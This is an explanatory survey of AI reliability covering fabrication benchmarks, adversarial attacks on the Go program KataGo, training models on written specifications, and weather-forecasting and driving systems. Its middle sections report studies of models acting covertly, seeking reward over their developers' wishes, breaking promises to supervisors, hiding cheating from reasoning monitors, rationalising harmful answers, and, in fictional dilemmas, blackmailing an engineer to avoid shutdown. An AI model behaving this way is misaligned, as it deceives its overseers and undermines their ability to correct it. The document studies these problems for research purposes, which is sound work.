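In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested successive GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. Newer and larger models gave more right answers, but they also declined to answer much less often, and they gave wrong answers to many of the questions that earlier models had avoided. The models also kept failing on some easy questions while solving much harder ones, so there was no range of difficulty in which users could trust the answers completely.

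Some models still show this pattern. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about more than 60,000 invented terms, events and other names that appear nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, so any information a model gives about them is fabricated. For example, when asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Gemma 3 12B named a town in New York. Six models tested on the full set fabricated more often when asked what something meant (33.4%) than when asked whether it existed (16.2%).

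The table shows the share of answers that models of different sizes fabricated on two kinds of question. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | What does this term mean? | Where did this happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 23% | 33% |
| Qwen3 4B | 9% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9% | 19% |
| Qwen3 14B | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 14% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 4% |
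| Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | 36% |

Among the Qwen3 models, fabrication mostly fell with size up to 14 billion parameters and then rose sharply. The larger Llama model was also worse on most questions, though it comes from a later version of Llama, so size may not be the reason.

Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that larger models are less reliable in long answers because their errors build up faster. In one test of factual writing, the rate of unsupported claims rose from 63.0% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end for the smallest Qwen3 model, and from 11.1% to about 28% for the largest. These are relative increases of 13.9% and 152.8%. The largest model's errors grew faster, but it was still far more accurate at the end, so the paper's title is an overstatement.

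Chakrabarti also found that in an 8-billion-parameter model, a claim was 1.7 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim as if it followed a supported one. In the smallest model, the ratio was 1.1. This is some evidence that early mistakes cause later ones, as theory suggests they can.

The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest, because Chakrabarti's models wrote about real topics, where knowing more helps, while Jung and Gonen asked about things no one can know anything about. Both studies also found that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did worse than the 14-billion one on some tests, and it was also less reliable on IFEval++. The cause may be how its developers trained that model, rather than size in general.

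Differences between models of similar size can be larger than differences within a family. Gemma 2 9B fabricated meanings for 28% of the invented terms, and Gemma 3 12B for 87%. Extra training in a specialist field can reduce fabrication or increase it. A medical version of Gemma fabricated much less about medical terms than the general model it came from (47% against 90%), but a legal version of Mistral fabricated more about legal terms (90% against 64%). What developers reward during training, including whether a model may say it doesn't know, therefore seems to matter at least as much as scale.

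Refusing more often only partly solves the problem. The models that were best at rejecting invented concepts also tended to refuse more questions about real ones. Jung and Gonen checked 64 answers in which a model had properly declined, and 17% still contained a false statement about something related. They observed that commercial chatbots often avoid the problem by searching the web, which helps less with obscure topics that return a few matches.

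### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

KataGo is a Go program that learned mostly by playing against itself and is much stronger than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to beat it. They kept KataGo unchanged and rewarded the attacker for winning. The attacker eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker.

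In this simple strategy, the attacker lets KataGo form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late to save it, though a decent human player would see the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without help from a computer during play.

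KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Pelrine, Wang and Gleave, tested this repair. They also tried training KataGo repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its convolutional network with a transformer in case convolution's built-in assumptions had caused the weakness.

| Repair | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
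|---|---|
| Added ring positions | 91% |
| Repeated training against attackers | 81% |
| Transformer instead of convolution | 78% |

Some repairs worked against known attacks, but none worked against an attacker trained specifically to beat the repaired program. Most of the new attacks were variants of the same ring strategy. This happened even though Go should be an easy case for repair, since the programs can generate unlimited games for training. Normal opponents don't use the ring strategy, but an attacker who can practise against a system can find distribution shifts that ordinary use would almost never produce.

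### What repeated runs can show about rare failures

Repeated runs are a good way to measure frequent failures. Unlike a single run, they can show whether an agent fails on the same few tasks or at random, and whether an update has made a model less consistent.

Five attempts per task are too few to detect rarer failures. An agent that fails a task one time in ten will still succeed on all five attempts 59% of the time, and will then look perfectly reliable on that task. Combining tasks helps only somewhat. The 26 airline tasks give 130 runs, so if none of them contains a certain serious error, the 3/n rule puts its rate below about 2.3%. If the error depends on the task rather than chance, repeated attempts at each task add little information, and the bound is closer to 12%. Demonstrating the accuracy that Rabanser and colleagues want for unsupervised work would take 3,000 to 300,000 runs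 without a failure, on tasks like those in actual use.

Repeating a task also can't reveal a mistake that an agent makes every time, unless someone already knows the right answer. For example, an agent that always applies the wrong refund policy is perfectly consistent. More games against ordinary opponents would not have revealed KataGo's problem either. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left attacks out of their study, so even a perfect score on all twelve of their measures would not show how an agent behaves when someone tries to make it fail.

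## Training models to follow a written specification

If an agent always applies the wrong refund policy, someone has to give it the right one, most simply by putting it in the agent's instructions. Developers also train models on written rules so that the models follow them even when the instructions don't include them.

### The objective as a short specification

A training objective is itself a very short specification, usually of a proxy that is easier to measure than what the designers want. CSET distinguishes between the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (the proxy they write down), and the revealed specification (what the system does). For example, designers who want a robot to move a mug without breaking anything might write a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The robot's behaviour then reveals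 what the formula left out.

Many proxies are good enough. Predicting the next word, for example, is a powerful though imperfect proxy for giving sensible replies. But a proxy can fail. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the objective. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the program found a harbour where the targets kept reappearing. It circled there, repeatedly catching fire, and never finished the race, but it still scored about 20% higher than human players did on average.

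Anyone who watches the boat can see the problem. Amazon's engineers needed several months to find a subtler problem in a tool that rated job applicants. They had trained the tool on the résumés of people the company had hired, and it learned to rate résumés lower if they had phrases like "women's chess club captain".

Designers can also base the reward on people's judgements instead of a formula. In one experiment, people watched pairs of videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. Training rewarded the kind of movement they chose, so nobody had to define a backflip. However, this method rewards whatever looks right to the people judging, which is another proxy for what the designers want.

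### From a written rule to a training signal

Developers now write much longer specifications for chatbots. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document with "both background values and explicit, legible rules", which the company revises as it learns from use and public feedback. To train a model on such a document, developers still have to convert its sentences into a numerical objective that a computer can optimise.

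Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, combined the main ways of doing this. They wrote a constitution with five rules for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. The cheese rule is useful because the model had no such preference beforehand, so any change must come from the training. It reached the model as follows:

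1. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes documents that describe the rules in various settings. gpt-oss-20b learns to predict the words of these documents, just as it learned from ordinary text.
2. Another Claude model writes questions to which one of the rules applies. gpt-oss-20b answers them with the constitution in front of it and an instruction to consider it while reasoning.
3. The researchers discard answers and reasoning that conflict with the constitution. They train the model on the rest with the constitution removed, so that it learns to answer this way unprompted.
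4. The model answers further questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts as a grader, scoring each answer against the constitution.
5. The computer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The last step compares several answers to the same question. In the standard form of the method, the signal for answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where r_i is the answer's score, r̄ is the average score of the group and s is the standard deviation. Suppose the model answers a question about cheese four times, and three answers get a score of 1 while one gets 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the signal is +0.58 for each of the three good answers and −1.73 for the bad one. Training then raises the probability of the good answers and lowers that of the bad one.

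In this stage, the whole constitution thus reaches the model as one number per answer, and that number depends on how the grader interprets the text. If the grader misses a well-hidden lie, training rewards the lie. The grader's score is still a proxy, though a much richer one than the score in a boat race.

The training worked well for the preferences but less well for honesty. Afterwards the model almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, which it had rarely done before. Its scores for science knowledge and instruction following ended close to where they started. On one honesty test, the model lied less after the third step, but after the fifth it lied almost as often as it had originally.

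### Deliberative alignment and its successors

OpenAI introduced the best-known method of this kind, deliberative alignment, in 2024 and used it on its o1 models. Given a request and the relevant safety policies, a reasoning model writes out its reasoning and an answer. Developers then train a model on that reasoning without showing it the policies, so it learns to recall and apply the relevant rule. Compared with GPT-4o, an earlier model, o1 resisted jailbreaks better and also refused fewer harmless requests. Improving on both measures matters because a model can easily do better on either one alone by refusing everything or nothing.

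The result depends on the teacher model, which writes the training examples. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), larger teacher models gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, and some of the trained model's remaining unsafe behaviour came from its base model.

In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used the method to train o3 on a short specification against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. After training, o3 acted covertly in 0.4% of tests, down from 13%. But it also noticed more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the fall.

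Models can also reason about a specification without extra training. In *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), a model first considers how to be helpful, then applies the safety rules near the end of its reasoning, and finally checks its plan against the whole specification. This improved compliance with little extra computation. Generating several answers and using a reward model to choose the best one mostly improved helpfulness and did little for safety, probably because that reward model gave more weight to content.

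### The 81% reduction in CAPE

*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) reports the largest improvement over preference training. In this method, people write requirements as small programs wherever they can. One program checks that the number a model enters into a calculator matches the number it worked out. If the model worked out 7.095 and entered 7.1, the program flags the error, a correction step changes the entry to 7.095, and the program checks it again. The model then trains on the corrected answer.

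Before a program can check an answer, another model, which Ball calls the extractor, has to pull out the relevant parts, such as the calculator entry or the citations. The table gives the average share of violations over three kinds of task: using a calculator, avoiding dangerous code, and citing supplied documents.

| Method | Violations |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.1% |
| Training on people's preferences | 13.1% |
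| Self-criticism using general principles | 10.1% |
| Self-criticism using specific principles | 7.5% |
| Rewards from the checking programs | 6.2% |
| Preference training on the programs' verdicts | 5.8% |
| CAPE with an open model as extractor | 5.6% |
| First of eight answers to pass the checks, no training | 4.5% |
| CAPE with Claude Opus 4.5 as extractor | 2.5% |

The 81% reduction compares 2.5% with 13.1%. Much of it seems to come from having precise requirements, however they are used. Preference training does about as well as CAPE with an open extractor when the preferences come from the same checks, and simple filtering does better than both. CAPE's correction step may help, but the version that clearly does best also used a much stronger model to read its answers.

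The result also depends on the baseline, which was bound to do worse on a test of citations because it was trained on people's judgments of which answer was better overall, not whether each one cited its sources properly. The two kinds of training can evidently work together. When Ball followed CAPE with ordinary preference training, violations rose only from 2.5% to 2.9%, while the share of comparisons that the model won rose from 56.1% to 63.7%.

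There is reason to be cautious about all these numbers. Ball, who works for the company that developed CAPE, says the base model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 4, but Meta's April 2025 release of Llama 4 included no model of that size. Other researchers would need to find out which model was used before they could repeat the experiment.

### Contradictions in the documents

CAPE settles conflicts between requirements with a fixed order of priority. Published specifications for chatbots leave many conflicts to the model's judgement. For example, if a user asks how to set different prices for regions with different incomes, the model has to weigh the success of the business against fairness to its customers, and a specification can list both as goals without ranking them.

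Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere generated many such dilemmas and gave them to twelve models from four companies. The models' responses differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers used these disagreements to look for faults in OpenAI's Model Spec, and found contradictory principles and ambiguous passages.

Different companies' models may disagree because the companies want different things, which is not a fault. But when models trained on the same document disagree, or graders can't agree on whether an answer complies, the document doesn't determine the right behaviour, and more training on it will only reinforce one grader's interpretation. The same problem arose with IronFleet's specification, but it is harder to detect in ordinary language, which has no proof checker.

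### Later training that rewards something else

Models usually go through several stages of training, and a later stage can work against the specification. To test this, Khursheed and colleagues took the models that had learned the constitution and rewarded them for breaking it. One experiment rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Another trained them on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating.

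The original gpt-oss-20b went from answering 8% of the rewritten harmful requests to 82% after 60 steps of this training. The models with the constitution had reached 60% by then, but after 120 steps they answered about as many as the original. When the models were still rewarded for following the constitution on some other requests, the rate rose more slowly, reaching 65% after 120 steps. This did not reduce cheating on the programming tasks.

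The models retained their rules. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning before the answer included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a crime was not violent. This happened in 34% of the original model's harmful answers after the same training. The constitution thus changed how the models justified harmful answers more than it changed their behaviour, although a person or program monitoring the reasoning can at least look for these justifications.

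Some of the earlier training did survive. On written tasks quite unlike the programming ones, the models with the constitution still cheated about half as often as the original. Khursheed and colleagues point out that their rewards were deliberately artificial, and they tested only one fairly small model. A company would not knowingly reward harmful answers, but it could easily reward cheating by accident if its programming tests have loopholes.

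A very small amount of conflicting data can make a model much less likely to follow a written specification. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional charter for sending out trading ships. They then gave it 8,192 examples of the task in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13%.

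The two versions of the model were nearly indistinguishable in conversation. Both could describe the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate, so asking a model about its principles is a poor test of whether it acts on them.

The researchers chose a fictional charter so that nothing the model already knew could affect the result. Real models get far more training in honesty and avoiding harm than this one got in shipping rules, and from many more sources, so 164 bad examples would probably do less damage to them. Baines and colleagues also say that companies may use better versions of the method than the public knows about.

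### Serving the grader

A model that scores well with a grader may have learned to follow the specification or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards following the specification. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

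They trained two copies of the same model on made-up documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and a developer that prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_1 - \text{rate}_2$$

where rate₁ is how often the first copy uses the style, and rate₂ is how often the second does. A copy that serves the grader follows the grader's supposed taste, so the gap is large and positive. If it serves the developer, the gap is negative. Teaching the model only about the grader would not have been enough, since the model might have assumed that users wanted the same style.

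The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training progressed. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, changed much less, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needs that tool to finish its task.

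| Stage of training | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so an ordinary test of honesty could have made it look like an improvement. In another example, which the researchers picked because it was striking, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4.

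Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, that reward-seeking is hard to train away because punishing a bad answer may only teach the model what that particular grader penalises. They expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) explains mathematically why some traits spread during such training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

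These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show how any released model behaves. More recently, Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is good for users whatever the reason, but we can't tell from a lower rate of cheating alone whether a model follows its rules or expects a strict grader.

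### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Developers often learn about cheating by reading a model's written reasoning, so they may be tempted to penalise the model for reasoning about cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google did this by accident, because a penalty for taking improper shortcuts also applied to the reasoning.

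Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any product. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

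If those features track cheating accurately, then for every 100 cases at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent cases rose from about 11 to 46, while open ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning it in the other run. Google cites the episode as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning, and Khursheed and colleagues also left reasoning out of their grader's scores. Both accept a less thorough specification, covering only what the model does, to keep the evidence of how it got there.

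### Detailed rules and general principles

Ball argues for detailed rules because people can agree on whether a model has followed them. Five people judged 500 answers, and Ball measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.42 on whether an answer was good medical advice, and 0.73 on whether it recommended only drugs on the hospital's approved list and flagged dangerous combinations. It was 0.98 when they ran a program to decide, but that figure means little because everyone ran the same program. Models that criticised answers using general principles agreed with each other only 67% of the time. OpenAI adds that explicit rules are concrete enough for the public to examine and question.

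The argument for teaching principles is that no list of rules covers every situation, and a model still has to act sensibly in the ones the list misses. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and found that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can help that behaviour carry over to new situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications, then gave both the same examples of good behaviour, and the models adopted different values. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, models that had learned only rules tended to reinterpret them to justify what they were doing. The documents also had to present the behaviour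 as a consequence of the value, because mentioning both was not enough.

Khursheed and colleagues tested this too and found almost no difference. They wrote three versions of their constitution: one without reasons, one in which the rules apply because the constitution assigns them, and one that derives the other rules from America's interests. After the hostile training, all three models gave harmful answers about equally often and made the same kinds of excuse. This does not refute the earlier studies, because "Don't cause harm, because it would hurt American exports of AI" gives a weak reason. An explanation might also help a model in new situations but not protect it against training that rewards the opposite behavior. Each version went through the constitution training only once, so small differences could easily have been missed.

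Baines and colleagues' results show that a model can generalise from a written rule to behaviour it has never practised, but not dependably. Their final examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, and only the documents covered the other two. The documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain was even smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them.

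Detailed rules therefore seem better wherever people can say exactly what they want and test for it, as with the approved drugs. Other tasks need principles, since nobody is likely to write a complete specification for open-ended work. The principles should probably come with many worked examples.

### Tendency or guarantee

Training with CAPE reduced rule violations but did not eliminate them, although Ball writes that it "guarantees satisfaction of these requirements". A model given the approved-drug rule only in its instructions broke it in 12.3% of cases, while a model trained with CAPE broke it in 1.1%. In a hospital that asks for 1,000 recommendations a day, violations would fall from 123 to 11 a day. A model trained with CAPE still broke a rule about when to pass a customer on to a human in 4.2% of cases.

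These rates also depend on conditions that a guarantee would not need. They apply only to requests like those in the test. Before any hostile training, for example, gpt-oss-20b refused every harmful request in one test as originally written but answered some of them when they were put in mathematical form. The rates apply to only one version of a model, and later training can undo them without changing the model's description of its rules. They may apply only when the model treats its output as being graded. CompCert's proof, in contrast, remains valid as the compiler is used and covers every program that meets its assumptions.

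Training a model on a specification therefore gives it a tendency to follow that specification, which can be strong. Developers have to measure this tendency again after each update, using the model's behaviour instead of its stated principles, and preferably in situations that don't look like tests. If a single violation would be serious, they also need something outside the model to enforce the rule.

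## Weather forecasting and driving: both approaches in daily use

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two global forecasting systems side by side. The older one, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), uses equations that people wrote. The newer one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), was trained on past weather and went into operation in 2025. Both start from the same estimate of the current weather, and within days anyone can check which forecast was more accurate. Companies also use both approaches in self-driving cars and publish results, but a fair comparison is much harder there.

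### Stepping the weather forward

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes, which in the IFS are about 9 kilometres wide and stacked in 137 layers. Each box has a temperature, wind, pressure and humidity. The laws of motion and heat determine how fast these numbers change, so the computer can move them forward a few minutes at a time. In its simplest form, one step is

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Delta t \, f(x_t)$$

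where x is the full set of numbers, Δt is the length of the step, and f is the rate of change according to the laws. Suppose the wind blows from the west at 10 metres a second, and the air is 1°C colder for every 100 kilometres further west. In an hour, the wind brings in air from 36 kilometres away, so the temperature falls by 0.36°C.

Many clouds are smaller than a grid box, so people write approximate formulas for their average effect. Nobody has proved these formulas accurate, and nobody can specify what next Tuesday's weather should be. The IFS is therefore closer to an extreme case of built-in structure than to a system specified in the way a compiler is.

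Trained weather models learn to advance the atmosphere from one analysis to the next, where an analysis is a best estimate of the weather everywhere at one moment (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). AIFS moves forward six hours at a time, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps, each starting from the output of the one before.

Most of AIFS's training examples come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the weather of past decades. Nobody measured the wind over every patch of ocean in 1985, so ERA5 fills the gaps with short forecasts from a 2016 version of the IFS, corrected by the available observations. *MAUSAM* (2025) reports that AIFS trained on ERA5 data for 1979–2018 and then on ECMWF's operational analyses. AIFS therefore learned from data that the laws of motion helped to produce, although its designers didn't build those laws into it as others built rotational symmetry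 into networks for molecules. It also gets the starting point for its forecasts from a physics-based system every day, so AIFS and the IFS compete only at predicting how the weather changes from there.

After AIFS went into operation, this dependence caused blobs of rain to appear in its forecasts far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) traced them to an update that improved the IFS but changed the soil moisture in the starting data, a case of distribution shift. AIFS had learned a false relationship between soil moisture and rain, which had done no obvious harm until then. ECMWF corrected the starting data and retrained AIFS with less weight on soil moisture, which also improved its scores slightly.

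### ECMWF's comparison

AIFS is now ahead on most measures. The table combines ECMWF's own results, mainly from Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*, with one outside study. Except in the row on waves and snow, the scores predate ECMWF's May 2026 upgrade of both systems.

| Forecast | Better system | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Most variables, near the ground and higher up | AIFS | Errors typically 5–15% smaller |
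| Rain and snowfall | AIFS | About 10%, worth half a day to a day of extra warning |
| Position of tropical cyclones | AIFS | Substantially smaller errors |
| Strength of tropical cyclones | IFS | AIFS makes them too weak |
| Temperature about 16 km up | IFS | Size not stated |
| Ocean waves and snow cover | AIFS | Waves substantially better, snow cover closer to observations |
| Wind at 9,246 weather stations, uncorrected | IFS | Substantially better at every range |

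The last row comes from *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026), which compared the two systems from July to November 2025. The result seems to conflict with ECMWF's finding that AIFS is ahead on surface wind, especially over Europe. One plausible reason is that AIFS's coarser 31-kilometre grid smooths out the hills and coasts that affect a particular station. ECMWF also found that AIFS's advantage for wind was larger over flat land. When Kocsis and Baran corrected both forecasts using past errors, most of the difference disappeared, and the IFS remained ahead mainly at short range.

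AIFS produces a forecast in less than a minute on one graphics processor, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*. ECMWF says the ensemble version runs over ten times as fast as the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. These figures cover only the forecast itself, not the physics-based work of estimating the current weather.

ECMWF still needs the IFS. AIFS produces output only every six hours, so it often misses the hottest moment of the day, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the IFS indispensable for fine detail and for interactions between the atmosphere and the rest of the Earth system. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* lists traces of rain in deserts and physically impossible patterns that can appear beyond ten days, particularly beneath high mountains.

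### Weather that breaks records

Average scores are a poor guide to accuracy on the rare days when a forecast matters most. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for all the times in 2020 when the weather on land broke the record in the trained models' data for that place and month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately. They then compared three trained models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the IFS's single high-resolution forecast.

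The trained models mostly did better than HRES over all days, but HRES did better on record heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time. The trained models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as though a soft ceiling kept their forecasts near the most extreme value in their training data.

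Two studies from October 2026 dispute this. Their first objection is that a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a day has a 90% chance of reaching 38°C and a 10% chance of reaching 42°C, in a place where the record is 40°C. The average is 38.4°C, so even a perfect model of this kind is 3.6°C too low whenever the record is broken. The shortfall grows as one selects more extreme days, even if the model extrapolates correctly.

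The objection explains the apparent ceiling but not why HRES had smaller errors. A single simulation picked at random from the same possibilities would give 38°C nine times out of ten. Its root-mean-square error on record days would be 3.8°C, slightly worse than the 3.6°C from forecasting the average, so HRES must have had some other advantage.

For temperature, HRES's advantage may have come from the data used for grading. Zhang and colleagues graded the main versions of the trained models against ERA5 but graded HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, which is common practice. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) graded all of them against the same data. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three trained models beat HRES when graded against ERA5, and HRES beat all three when graded against the operational analysis. The second result agrees with Zhang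 and colleagues' own check, in which HRES beat versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather when graded against the operational analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset. The original finding is therefore fairly solid for wind but not for temperature.

The second objection is that forecasters now use ensembles, which are sets of slightly different forecasts. If 15 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the ensemble gives it a 30% chance. The Brier score then measures the error as

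$$(p - o)^2$$

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it did not. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the record falls and 0.09 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Counting both kinds of day matters, because otherwise a system could do well by forecasting a record every day.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two trained ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the IFS ensemble for heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the trained ensembles' Brier scores for records were 24% and 21% better than the IFS ensemble's. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

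However, a simple statistical correction, fitted to two earlier years of IFS forecasts, cut the share of records the IFS missed to 9–16%. It also improved the IFS's Brier score by 14%, though the score was still worse than those of the trained ensembles. Much of the physics-based system's error on heat records was therefore systematic, and adjusting a few fitted numbers could reduce it.

Here too the result depends on which data count as the truth. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. The trained ensembles clearly won when scored against the operational analysis, which they were trained on, but had mixed results against ERA5. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used thermometer readings from 5,778 stations, where WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10–19% better than the IFS's. This is the best evidence for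 the trained models, although half of the station records were hotter than any forecast in their ensembles.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four trained ensembles and also found that they outperformed the IFS for most heat and cold records when scored against ERA5, with mixed results for wind. But in two-day forecasts, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records came from days when no record fell, so it was better at avoiding false alarms but hardly better at forecasting the records that happened. For extreme cold records, the improvement came from the records themselves. Only 28 heat cases exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations of the local maximum for that calendar month, which is too few to say much yet about the most extreme heat.

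### Local records and unfamiliar weather

Trained weather models can transfer what they have learned from one place to another, but they do much worse with a kind of event they have never seen anywhere. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from work by Sun and colleagues. GraphCast and AIFS forecast the 2024 floods in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the highest amount in their training data for the region. Similar storms had occurred elsewhere. But FourCastNet had trouble forecasting the strongest tropical cyclones when researchers removed all strong ones from its training data.

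Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and still found physics-based models generally better at predicting records and the peak strength of intense events. They left out preprints, so the review does not include the two October studies. They also note that almost all the tests of records used models that predict an average.

Europe's record heatwaves of 2026 tested both approaches in daily use. *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026* (Magnusson, 2026) examined forecasts for London on 26 May and Angers, France, on 24 June. In the last days before each heatwave, the trained AIFS was closer to the observed temperature than the physics-based IFS. The IFS has underestimated heatwave peaks for years, and no one has found a clear cause. Two examples are weak evidence, and AIFS was too warm on average over Germany that summer, but these results count against the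 claim that trained models always fail on record-breaking weather.

### Combining physics and training

NeuralGCM, which Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues, mostly at Google, published in 2024, combines both approaches in one model. Conventional equations calculate how air moves on a coarse grid, and a neural network replaces the approximate formulas for clouds and other small processes. The researchers trained the network while it was running with the equations, so it learned corrections that work over many steps. NeuralGCM was competitive with ECMWF's ensemble for forecasts up to 15 days. But it did not extrapolate to substantially different future climates, so the equations of motion did not make the learned part reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

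Most hybrids keep the physics-based and trained models separate. The most common kind corrects a finished physics-based forecast, and Messori and colleagues found large and consistent gains from this for many types of extreme weather. Other researchers steer a physics-based model with a trained one. Canadian researchers nudged the large weather patterns in their physics-based model towards GraphCast's and left the fine detail to the physics-based model. The nudged model was more accurate and still produced a full, physically consistent set of variables. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, a detailed physics-based model gave useful warnings of extreme rain 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied the surrounding weather, compared with 3 days when a physics-based global model did.

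ECMWF is now working on a system in which AIFS would guide the large-scale patterns of the IFS ensemble. This division makes sense because AIFS scores better on a cyclone's track and the IFS on its strength. However, the system would still have to run the energy-intensive IFS, so most of the energy saving would be lost.

### Modules and end-to-end driving

Designers of self-driving cars traditionally divided the task into modules. Perception turns camera images and other sensor data into a list of objects, prediction estimates where each will move, planning chooses a path, and control steers the car. Engineers can write a specification for each connection between modules and test each module separately. If the car hits a cyclist, they can check whether the perception module listed the cyclist.

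The list also limits the information available to the planner. A cyclist who looks over one shoulder is probably about to turn, but if the list contains only positions and speeds, it omits the glance. In an end-to-end system, one network turns camera images into steering commands, and training on recorded driving adjusts the whole network. It can learn to use the glance without anyone having thought of it. But nobody can easily tell from the network's internal numbers whether it detected the cyclist.

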